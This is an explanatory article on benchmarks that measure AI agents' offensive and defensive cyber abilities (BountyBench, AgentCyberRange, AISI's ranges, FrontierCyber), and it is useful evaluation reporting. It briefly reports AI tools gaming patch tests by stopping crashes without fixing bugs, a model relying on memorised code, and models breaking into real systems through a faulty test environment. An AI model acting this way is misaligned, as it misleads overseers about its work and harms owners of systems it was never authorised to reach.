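BountyBench tests agents on defence as well as attack, using flaws that have already earned someone a reward. Each of its 40 flaws provides three tasks: finding the flaw, exploiting it and repairing it. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had built Cybench, published it in May 2025.

### Forty paid reports

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a security flaw to the people responsible for the software. Zhang and colleagues took BountyBench's 40 flaws from reports to public bounty programmes, and 85% of the reports became public in 2024 or 2025. The flaws are in 25 open-source projects, including the web framework Django, the file-transfer program curl, and many tools for building AI applications, such as LangChain and MLflow. Judging by their official classifications, none of the flaws is a memory-safety bug. The most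 common type, with 14 flaws, is broken access control, where the software lets people see or change things they shouldn't.

The rewards for reporting a flaw range from $40 to $30,485. Repairing each flaw earns a further reward, about a quarter as large on average.

The team picked the flaws by hand for their economic importance, so a BountyBench score, unlike a CVE-Bench score, doesn't estimate success on a defined group of flaws. But every task comes with a working exploit and repair, which anyone can run to confirm that the task is solvable. Each system and each task took up to tens of hours to prepare.

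### How each task is checked

| Task | What the agent gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Source code and a running system | An attack that works before the repair and fails after it |
| Exploit | Also the full bug report and the script that checks the attack | An attack that passes the check before the repair and fails it afterwards |
| Patch | Source code and details of the flaw | A repair that stops the known exploit and leaves the software working |

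In the Detect task, the agent writes a script that carries out an attack and reports whether it worked. The grader runs the script on the system before and after the repair, as CyberGym does with crashing inputs. This comparison works for any kind of harm, so BountyBench, unlike CVE-Bench, doesn't need a separate check for each outcome.

If the agent finds a different flaw, its attack still works after the repair, so the grader does not count it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can recognise only vulnerabilities they have added to the benchmark. An agent that discovered a serious zero-day would normally score nothing for it, so the Detect score is a minimum estimate of the ability to find flaws.

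A second check looks for damage that the agent's script misses. For Lunary, the platform for AI developers, it tests whether the service still responds, protected data is intact and any secrets have leaked. In a task on PyTorch Lightning, a tool for training AI models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet crashed the application, but its script did not register the crash as a success. The attempt counted because the second check detected the crash. The intended flaw allowed code execution, but another of the 40 flaws lets an attacker crash the same software, so this check may sometimes credit an agent for exploiting a flaw other than the intended one.

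A Patch attempt succeeds only if it stops the exploit and the repaired software still passes the project's own tests and basic health checks. Without those tests and checks, an agent could succeed by deleting the program. One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's repairs to PyTorch Lightning stopped the attack but failed because it passed only 43 of the 50 required tests of core functions.

### Results with more and less information

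Zhang and colleagues ran the Detect task at three levels of information. The agent knew nothing about the flaw at the first level, and knew its general kind, such as a missing permission check, at the second. At the third, it also had the title of the bug report, which for Lunary revealed that a user could delete any organisation's project. The Exploit task is a fourth level, in which the agent has the full report.

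The table shows how many of the 40 flaws each agent succeeded on at least once in up to three attempts. The custom agents use a scaffold based on Cybench's.

| Agent | Detect, no information | Detect, kind of flaw | Detect, kind and title | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 5 | 8 | 19 | 24 | 36 |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 2 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 36 |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 10 | 23 | 35 |
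| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 4 | 7 | 27 | 24 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 22 | 20 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 18 |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 15 | 14 |

A custom agent using DeepSeek-R1 detected one flaw when given no information about it, exploited 15 and repaired 20. For Codex CLI with o3, the paper's summary gives an Exploit score of 47.5%, but its task-by-task records show 24 successes, or 60%.

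The average success rate of the seven agents in the table rose from 4% with no information to 8% when they were told the kind of flaw, 24% when they were given the title and 50% when they were given the full report. The title helped much more than the kind of flaw, probably because it often points to a particular function. In one curl task, the title included the CVE number, which Claude Code used to look up the official description of the flaw.

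The last step, to the Exploit task, adds information but also requires the attack to pass a particular check. Codex CLI with o3 failed the Exploit task for six flaws that it had detected when given only their kind and title. It had detected one of these, in the chat application LibreChat, with no information at all. Chance or refusals may explain some of these failures, but the tasks do not simply get easier with each level.

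Zhang and colleagues argue that varying how much information agents receive keeps the benchmark useful, because testers can give less as agents improve. There was plenty of room to do this in 2025, when only Codex CLI with o3 scored clearly above zero without any information.

The agents do not seem to have detected flaws by recalling them from training data. Flaws published after the relevant model's training data ended accounted for $7,920 of the $9,700 in rewards for successful detections. The agents mentioned the correct CVE number in 49 detection runs, but only three of those runs succeeded, all on the curl flaw whose title contained the number. Today's models were trained later, so this evidence does not apply to them.

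Published results for stronger models are scarce. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) tested a multi-agent system from Google on BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym. One group of agents proposes flaws and rejects the poorly supported ones. Another plans an attack, tries it and revises the plan based on the result. The system also keeps notes from earlier tasks, which may have helped on BountyBench, where several flaws are often in the same project. The paper reports success rates of over 60% for exploitation and 20% for detection. The detection figure probably comes mainly from BountyBench, the only one of the three with a separate detection task. If so, it would be an improvement on the 12.5% that Codex CLI with o3 achieved. The exploitation figure is no higher than the best BountyBench result of 2025.

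The best CyberGym scores for a single model have roughly quadrupled since 2025, so BountyBench's 2025 results almost certainly understate what current agents could do.

### Turning solved tasks into dollars

An agent's dollar score for Detect is the sum of the rewards paid for the flaws it found. Codex CLI with o3 found five without any information:

| Project | Reward for reporting the flaw |
|---|---|
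| Setuptools | $1,500 |
| Composio | $900 |
| AgentScope | $450 |
| LibreChat | $450 |
| Undici | $420 |
| Total | $3,720 |

These are 12.5% of the flaws but only about 6% of the reward money. The 39 published rewards add up to almost $60,000, including $30,485 for a single flaw in MLflow that no agent detected.

The same flaw makes the dollar scores for Patch a poor guide to the agents' relative ability, because its repair is worth $7,621, also about half the total. The custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 24 flaws worth $11,285, and the one with GPT-4.1 repaired 20 worth $4,420. Without the MLflow flaw, which only the Claude agent repaired, Claude's total would be $3,664 and GPT-4.1 would be ahead.

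Zhang and colleagues also report that agents completed $69,508 worth of repairs and $9,700 worth of detections. These totals count a flaw once for each agent that solved it. Counting each flaw only once gives $14,794 for repairs and $5,825 for detections.

Running Codex CLI with o3 on all 40 Detect tasks cost about $123 in model fees, which Zhang and colleagues subtract from the $3,720 to get an "economic impact" of about $3,600. A real bounty hunter with the same agent would probably earn less, because programmes generally pay only the first person to report a flaw. The hunter would also have to separate the agent's few correct findings from its many wrong ones, which the grader does in the benchmark.

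### What a bounty does not measure

A bounty is the price someone agreed to pay for a report, and it depends on the programme's budget and rules as well as on the flaw. Two of the MLflow flaws have the maximum severity rating of 10, but one earned $30,485 and the other $4,500. A flaw in the astronomy library Astropy that lets an attacker run commands earned $40, while a Django flaw that has a slightly lower severity rating and can only make a site unavailable earned $2,162.

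The harm from an attack depends on who uses the software and what data they keep in it, and the bounty may reflect neither. Zhang and colleagues assign no dollar value to the Exploit task and acknowledge that the harm from attacks is harder to quantify. The benchmark's dollar values therefore cover only the work that defenders pay for.

A flaw's bounty may not reflect what an attacker could earn from it. Zhuo and colleagues describe a criminal who makes cheap attempts on thousands of victims and needs only a few to succeed. To such an attacker, a flaw with a $125 bounty that is easier to exploit on many systems could be worth far more than one with a $1,500 bounty. Small, neglected systems may have no bounty programme, but Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to make them worth attacking.

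The dollar scores do support the more modest conclusion that some work for which software projects pay hundreds of dollars cost a few dollars to do with an agent in 2025, including failed attempts.

### Attack and repair scored separately

Codex CLI with o4-mini exploited fewer flaws than any other agent in the table but tied for first place on repairs. A benchmark that tested only attacks would have ranked it last, without measuring the repair ability that makes it useful to developers.

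The three coding agents, which use Codex CLI or Claude Code, were all much better at repair than at attack, while the custom agents were more balanced. Zhang and colleagues suggest that coding scaffolds have good tools for editing files, which help with repairs but not necessarily with exploits. o3's results support this, since it repaired 36 flaws in Codex CLI and 14 in the custom scaffold. However, the tools may explain only part of the gap, because the custom agents could call the model only 50 times and read at most 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) at once, while the coding agents had no such limits.

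Refusals also lowered some attack scores. Codex CLI refused on safety grounds in 14.1% of runs with o3 and 11.2% with o4-mini. The custom agent with o3 refused in only 0.37%, so the scaffold's instructions seem to affect refusals more than the model does.

How well agents repair flaws, compared with exploiting them, depends partly on what they are told. EVMbench, released by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026, sets the same three kinds of task for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. According to Cantina's *evmbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, the best scores were 72.2% for exploitation, 45.6% for detection and 41.5% for repair. But an agent repairing a contract in EVMbench normally has to find the flaw first. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on repair once it knew which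 mechanism was broken. This is nearly the same as the best Patch score on BountyBench, where the agent also knows what is wrong. In both benchmarks, finding the flaw was much harder than repairing it.

The best agent at one task may not be the best at another. In Shi and colleagues' CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at repairing a known flaw, but GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro found more flaws. Opus 4.5 found fewer partly because over half of its runs reached the spending limit and ended early.

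BountyBench's separate repair scores also show how often a repair breaks the software. The five custom agents stopped the known exploit 143 times, but in 47 of those cases (33%) the software then failed its tests. For the three coding agents, this happened in 11 of 118 cases (9%). Claude Code stopped the exploit for all 40 flaws but broke five of the programs.

A repair that passes may still be incomplete, because BountyBench usually tries only one exploit against it and the project's tests cover only some of the software's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues list both as limitations. Other patching benchmarks have a similar weakness. In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that AI tools can stop a crash without fixing the underlying bug, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference.

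Stronger models still have this problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex flaws. A repair counted only if it closed every known route to the flaw and caused no unwanted change in the software's behaviour. Both models had low success rates and often closed only some of the routes. The test was also harder than BountyBench because the researchers sometimes gave the models incomplete or wrong information. The results are a good reason to treat BountyBench's 90% as an upper estimate of how many flaws the agents really fixed, though they don't show how far that figure would fall under stricter checks.

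## Cyber ranges: from a web application into a network

CVE-Bench and BountyBench test an agent on one application or system at a time. In a real intrusion, breaking into an application is often only the first stage. The attacker then uses the compromised machine to reach others, collects passwords, and works towards whatever is valuable. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an agent has to carry out a series of these steps.

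The AI Security Institute (AISI) began building ranges because CTF exercises leave out most of this work. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes a typical exercise as a handful of machines that can all reach one another, with few false leads and little monitoring. Organisers seldom ask competitors to explore a realistic network because doing so is slow and often dull. Ghanem thinks this exploration probably exposes the important limits on AI agents. Realistic ranges are also scarce, partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

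In June 2026, a team at Fudan University released AgentCyberRange, a public set of such tests built on real web applications and eight simulated company networks.

### Two stages with separate scores

Liu and colleagues divide an attack into web exploitation, which gets the attacker into a machine exposed to the internet, and post-exploitation, which extends the attack from there to the rest of the network. Their benchmark has separate targets and a separate score for each stage. With a single score for the whole attack, an agent that was good at moving through networks would get no credit if it could not break into the first machine.

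An agent in any of the eight networks still has to capture an entry machine before it can go further, so a low network score can also reflect weakness at that first step.

The targets for web exploitation are 15 real applications, including WordPress, the online-shop software PrestaShop and the AI tool ComfyUI. Of the 110 vulnerabilities, 56 were publicly known, 18 were zero-days that the team had reported to the developers, and 36 were artificial. The team placed the artificial ones where an agent can reach them only after logging in or working through several pages. No model could have learned about these 36 from earlier public reports, but the full dataset is now online, so future models may train on it.

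The eight networks have 156 machines in all, with 15 to 23 in each. Only three to six machines per network are part of the intended attack path, and the other 113 in total are decoys or supporting services. The agent can't reach most machines directly from outside, so it has to go through one it has already captured. Some networks run anti-virus software, and in some, machines are restarted during the test to check whether the agent can keep its access. In a few, another AI agent defends the network by reacting to suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins.

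### How the benchmark verifies a break-in

For web flaws, the agent submits a script that demonstrates each attack. The verifier first checks that the script has a real effect, such as returning a random value from a protected database, much as CVE-Bench does. It then checks that the script attacked the same web address as the reference solution. CVE-Bench lacks this second check, so it credited the attack on the payroll system's login form. AgentCyberRange would credit that attack only if the flaw were also on its list.

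In the networks, the agent must leave a file in a specified folder on each machine it captures. If the task requires full control of the machine, only an administrator can write to that folder. The verifier checks for these files periodically, so the agent gets credit for each machine it captures, even if it never reaches the end of the path.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both checks may miss partial progress or a valid attack by another route.

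### What six systems achieved

Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold with the same prompts and tools. Each had up to 150 steps per web application and 500 per network, with a two-hour limit. The table shows the results when the agent received only the target's address, as an average over three runs and as the share solved in at least one.

| Model and scaffold | Web, average | Web, any run | Networks, average | Networks, any run |
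|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max in Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 in Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 had a clear lead in the networks but only a slight one on the web applications, where it beat Opus 4.7 by fewer than two flaws per run. Its results also varied a good deal between runs. It found 31 different flaws over three runs, but the published figures imply that it found only about five of them in all three.

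The single-run network scores are all multiples of 1/41, so the percentages appear to be shares of 41 targets, not of the 156 machines. GPT-5.5's 31.7% would then mean that it reached about 13 targets per run. Most of the machines are decoys, which would explain why there are fewer targets than machines.

The same two-hour limit probably cut off more of GLM-5.1's runs than GPT-5.5's, since GLM-5.1 spent an average of 111 minutes on each network and GPT-5.5 spent 85. Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 runs, which Liu and colleagues left out of its score. Counting them as failures, as Vals AI does, would have lowered the score.

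Liu and colleagues also repeated the tests with two levels of hints, which help to show where the agents got stuck. These are GPT-5.5's average scores:

| Level | Hint for web applications | Score | Hint for networks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 16.1% | None | 31.7% |
| 1 | The addresses of the vulnerable pages | 32.1% | A map of the network | 32.5% |
| 2 | Also the kind of flaw on each page | 33.0% | Also the weaknesses to exploit | 46.3% |

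Telling GPT-5.5 where to look doubled its score on the web applications, and telling it the kind of flaw added almost nothing. The kind of flaw had also helped little in BountyBench. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. Conventional web scanners have also long had trouble with pages deep inside an application.

A map made little difference in the networks. The agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, and they often failed to use the machines they had captured. In one network, they took over the company's internal wiki but did not search it properly for the login details they needed to reach the next machine. None of the six systems finished this path without hints, and neither did PentestGPT-V2, an agent with instructions and tools designed specifically for security testing.

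GPT-5.5 sometimes carried an attack through several stages. In one network, it captured an entry machine, found an administrator's login details there, and used them to get into a second segment and then a third. It missed the login details it needed for the last machine.

### Flaws outside the intended set

The web agents also found real vulnerabilities that were not on the benchmark's list. Some were already public; Liu and colleagues had not tried to list every known flaw in each application. Others were new, including one that GPT-5.5 found in ComfyUI.

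As in BountyBench, unlisted flaws that agents find do not count towards the score, so it underestimates what the agents found. The team had to check these findings by hand. Adding them to the score would leave it without a fixed total, because nobody knows how many unlisted flaws there are.

### The Last Ones and its 32 steps

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours. The designers left a route through the network for the agent to find.

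AISI scores each run by the number of steps completed and also reports how many runs reached the end. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16 steps and never finished.

Like ExploitBench's flags, steps show progress even when no model can finish. But average steps and full completions can rank models differently. Suppose two models each make four attempts at a 32-step range:

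| Model | Steps completed in each attempt | Average steps | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32, 32, 8, 8 | 20 | 2 of 4 |
| B | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 24 | 0 of 4 |

Model B has the higher average, but only Model A ever takes over the network. B may be unable to complete step 25, in which case more attempts would not help. A is less consistent but more dangerous to an organisation that would not notice failed attempts. A's advantage is smaller if the first failure would alert the defenders, because half of its attempts stop early.

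An average can also hide how much a model's runs vary. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the difference between the two models' averages came from those three complete runs.

GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview on average steps completed, with The Decoder reporting around 22 for both on a budget of 100 million tokens. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the full range in 2 of 10 runs, while Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* later reported 3 of 10. A difference of one run is too small to rank the two models.

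Help Net Security also reports that Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs in a later test, which used a newer version of the model, according to The Decoder. A rise from 3 to 6 could be due to chance, but the newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. The original version had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of Cooling Tower, so its failure there was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

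Mythos Preview was still completing steps as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that a higher limit would have raised its score.

AISI says The Last Ones is easier than many real targets. It has no defensive software or active defenders, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. The agent also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

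### Zero Energy: stronger controls and no planted route

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The corporate, management and research systems each have separate Windows accounts and permissions. Defences include software that automatically detects attacks on individual machines, and a dedicated computer for administrators' work. The agent is told to gain administrative control of the research systems and gets no hints about how to do it.

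The designers planted no route to the goal, so it might have proved impossible. Two models reached it, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

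An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer, but both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Their success rates do not distinguish the two models, so only time and cost show that GPT-6.2 Astra was better.

AISI reports that the Astra models went beyond applying known techniques. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This behaviour fits the test's design, since an agent can't succeed by recognising a planted weakness.

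GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less informative. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A count of full completions also doesn't show how far Sol got.

Time limits can greatly affect results. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so it would have failed all 12 runs under AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit.

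### Which limits remain

Zero Energy removes some of the limits of The Last Ones, but it still has no human defenders. AgentCyberRange's networks are weaker than Zero Energy's, but some include a simulated defender.

| Condition | The Last Ones | AgentCyberRange networks | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted route | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automatic defences | No | In some networks | Yes |
| Defender who responds | No | An AI agent, in some networks | No |
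| Consequence of raising an alarm | None | The defences may interfere, in some networks | Software may block the action, but nobody investigates |

The last two rows matter because the agents in AgentCyberRange were noisy. When anti-virus software removed one of their files, they could often change it and regain access. But they also kept attacking honeypots, which are fake systems set up to expose intruders, and left warnings in the logs. A real security team might have shut them out. Zero Energy doesn't show whether the Astra models would do better, because nobody was watching for them. Its median run times were 15 and 43 hours, so a security team that noticed the attack would have had plenty of time to respond.

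A network configuration error also made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended. The models could reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the internet-facing machines, though they still had no passwords for the company's systems. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a well-protected network from a position partly inside it, but weak evidence that they can break in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, similar to AgentCyberRange's two stages.

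Zorz lists further conditions that made the task easier. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its cyber safeguards off, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the released version.

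Zero Energy also differs from a real company's network in ways that could make it easier or harder to attack. It is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, so an attacker has less to search through but also fewer mistakes to exploit. AgentCyberRange also omits cloud services, along with phishing and attacks on the Windows account systems that Zero Energy is built around.

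## FrontierCyber: current software with no planted flaw

In FrontierCyber, an agent tries to break into products people use, such as phones, databases and browsers, without being told where a flaw might be. AISI's Zero Energy also had no planted attack route, but AISI built that network for the test. Irregular, FrontierCyber's developer, uses off-the-shelf software and hardware, and for many challenges Irregular doesn't know whether an attack route exists.

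Testers could instead insert new flaws into real software, but a model may remember the original code and notice what has changed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes a test by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws inserted into open-source programs. Code the model recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. FrontierCyber does not insert flaws, so models have no altered code to notice.

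### A fixed goal and an open route

For each challenge, Irregular specifies the system under attack, the breach the agent must achieve, and the agent's starting conditions, including its access, tools, information and budget. In one challenge, the agent controls a phone app with no special permissions and must obtain a file from the phone's Downloads folder. In another, the agent can reach the phone only by sending it a text message. The software challenges use components the way real services do, for example an image library inside a service that processes uploaded files.

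Irregular checks success by hiding a secret value that the agent should be able to get only by achieving the breach. Any route to the breach counts, so FrontierCyber doesn't need a judge like ExploitGym's, and agents get credit for using unexpected flaws, unlike in BountyBench. Irregular also inspects the solutions, which may reveal cases where an agent got the value through a mistake in the test set-up.

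An agent may find a serious flaw without reaching the goal, so Irregular also places markers that show partial progress. On one phone, for example, it installed an app with a unique name. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions. Experts review these partial results with help from an AI agent, whose grading Irregular has calibrated against the experts' own.

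### Four bands of predicted difficulty

Because the challenges have no known solution, Irregular has to estimate how hard each one is before any model attempts it. It considers the programming language, how readable the code is, how closely other researchers have examined it, how often they have found flaws in it, the strength of the mitigations, and how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. For a phone, it starts with the difficulty of comparable software, such as a browser if the attack begins with a web link, then adjusts for the goal and the device's settings.

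Irregular then assigns the challenge to one of four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. A single estimate may be badly wrong, so Irregular judges a model by its results across the whole suite and checks the estimates against what models achieve.

### Results in September 2026

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the same set of challenges:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
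|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. OpenAI also says that each success cost about a third as much with Astra, assuming the same price per token, across all of Irregular's tests, including the multi-stage attack suite CyScenarioBench.

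OpenAI found an even larger gap between Astra and Sol in a similar test of its own, Sandbox Bench. Astra succeeded on ten of the 22 targets and Sol on one. The targets resemble software that OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days. Unlike many FrontierCyber challenges, the targets come with source code.

Astra's 86 successes are not all discoveries, because some FrontierCyber challenges use old versions of software with publicly known flaws. In these, the agent mainly has to turn a flaw into an exploit. Irregular labels these challenges within the benchmark, but its published scores do not separate them from the rest. Astra did find several zero-days that Sol had missed, so at least part of its lead comes from discovery.

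Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have done much worse. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from July 2026, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* both report no solved challenges. Both models made partial progress, which Irregular describes but does not score. Kimi K3 did solve a scenario in CyScenarioBench, so its zero on FrontierCyber doesn't mean it can't complete an attack.

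Few FrontierCyber scores have been published for models released since September. Irregular does not run the benchmark on every model it assesses. For example, *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers only Irregular's two other suites. The closest evidence for a newer model is from Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra. That suggests further progress, but Zero Energy involves taking over a network of Windows machines, which is a different task from finding a new flaw in a phone.

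### Why Hard came out above Medium

Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones. Irregular does not explain the difference, which may be chance. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, they and the totals imply that there are roughly 90 to 125 Medium challenges and 45 to 95 Hard ones. Groups of that size can easily differ by nine percentage points by chance. Irregular also combines the same kinds of system with different goals, so the challenges may overlap, and an agent could use one database flaw to solve several Hard ones.

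The ranking may also be wrong for AI models. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, which presents an earlier difficulty score, aims for a measure that depends only on the challenge, whether the solver is a human or an AI. This is difficult because the same obstacle may take a human and a model very different amounts of effort. For example, Irregular considers how hard code is to read. A person may need days to work out what a program does without its source code, but Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, which tests this skill, within four attempts. A rating that treats unreadable code as a major obstacle would therefore overestimate how hard some challenges are for Astra.

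The prediction also has to cover both whether a usable flaw exists and how hard it would be to find. A small, simple program may look like a Medium target but contain no usable flaw, which makes the challenge impossible, while a large, complicated one may look Hard but contain several. Astra may therefore have scored lower on Medium because more of those challenges are impossible, rather than because the possible ones are harder.

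Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard, so the first three bands predicted almost nothing about its results. Astra did clearly better on Easy challenges than on the rest. The bands are therefore somewhat informative, but a "Hard" label does not yet reliably indicate that a challenge is hard for a model. Irregular could adjust the bands to fit the models' results, but if it moved every challenge that models failed into a higher band, the bands would add no information beyond the scores.

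### What an unsolved challenge means

A success in FrontierCyber is strong evidence of an agent's ability because the agent has broken into a real system, but a failure is much harder to interpret. As with ExploitGym, nobody knows how many of the challenges are possible. Together, Astra and Sol left at least 106 of the 226 unsolved. If scores stop rising, it will be difficult to tell whether models have stopped improving or have no flaws left to find.

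The zero on Elite challenges is also weak evidence of a limit, because there were only seven. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving each would fail all seven about 13% of the time.

Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning systems with all their usual defences in place. OpenAI's own experts got a different result when they gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but no guidance on where to look. Astra produced a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. That version of the browser turned out to lack some standard defences, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also produced a working attack on the kernel within 12 hours. OpenAI drew on these tests when it rated Astra's cyber ability as "Critical".

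The two results are compatible because the targets and conditions differed, but OpenAI's tests show that Irregular's finding is not a general limit on what Astra can do. FrontierCyber is better for comparing models, since each model attempts many targets from the same starting position. A long attempt at one or two targets, with as much computing power as the testers can provide, gives a better idea of the most a model can achieve.

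### A benchmark that changes with its targets

Developers update the software that FrontierCyber targets, and a challenge may become impossible once they fix the flaw. Irregular therefore records each version of the suite as a snapshot, which specifies the challenges, software versions and checks. Even within a snapshot, a hard challenge may become easy within months if someone publishes the flaw. Irregular's rule is to compare models only on the same snapshot and at the same time.

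Sol's two scores show why the rule matters. In June, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%. By September, Sol's score was 15%. The 29 added challenges probably don't explain the whole increase, because Sol would have had to solve 15 of them if the other 197 had stayed the same and it had again solved 19 of those. Irregular may have replaced some challenges or improved the scaffold, and some of the flaws may have become public.

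Astra's 38% should therefore be compared with Sol's 15%, not its 10%. Irregular confirms that the September comparison used one snapshot, but does not confirm that it ran both models at the same time. If it ran Astra later, some of the gap could come from flaws published between the two runs, though these are unlikely to explain a difference of 52 challenges.

In one of Sol's June challenges, the target was a runtime, a program that runs other programs. Its developers had added a fix to their public code 55 minutes before the test began. Sol noticed the change, suspected that it concerned security, and broke into the still unfixed version within five hours of the fix. Irregular calls this an "ε-day", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. Sol did not find the flaw entirely on its own, because the fix showed it where to look. But the developers did not release the fix to users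 until four days later, so an attacker could have done the same in that time.

### Private challenges and a tester with clients

Irregular keeps the challenges private. Publishing a challenge with a successful run would give attackers a working exploit and future models the answer. But outsiders cannot check the difficulty ratings, repeat the runs, or count how many challenges involve known flaws. Irregular also didn't report in its September post how many attempts each model had or how long each attempt lasted.

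Irregular carried out the Astra assessment with OpenAI, and its post thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing. A company that depends on AI developers for work has a reason to avoid upsetting them. There is no sign that this incentive lowered the scores, and Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could endanger real systems. A high score is also not necessarily bad for OpenAI, which sells its models to security teams as well.

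Another concern is the quality of Irregular's test environments. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a fault in one of them led models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to break into real computer systems. According to OpenAI's system card, Irregular said that Astra's tests ran without public internet access.

### Reporting the flaws that agents find

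When an agent finds a zero-day, Irregular reports it privately to the people responsible for the product so that they can fix it before the details become public. This is called responsible or coordinated disclosure. In its June post, Irregular said it had reported all the flaws that Sol found. In September, it was still reporting the flaws that Astra found.

Irregular describes the findings only in general terms because some of the flaws may still exist in systems people use. Astra's findings included flaws in a widely used open-source database system, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. For the browser test, Irregular disabled the sandbox that confines web content, so Astra's exploit alone would not have taken over a browser with ordinary settings.

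OpenAI follows a similar policy for flaws found in its own tests. It had Astra write the reports and suggest fixes, and sent the findings to the developers. It did not publish the product names, detailed configurations or workings of the exploits.

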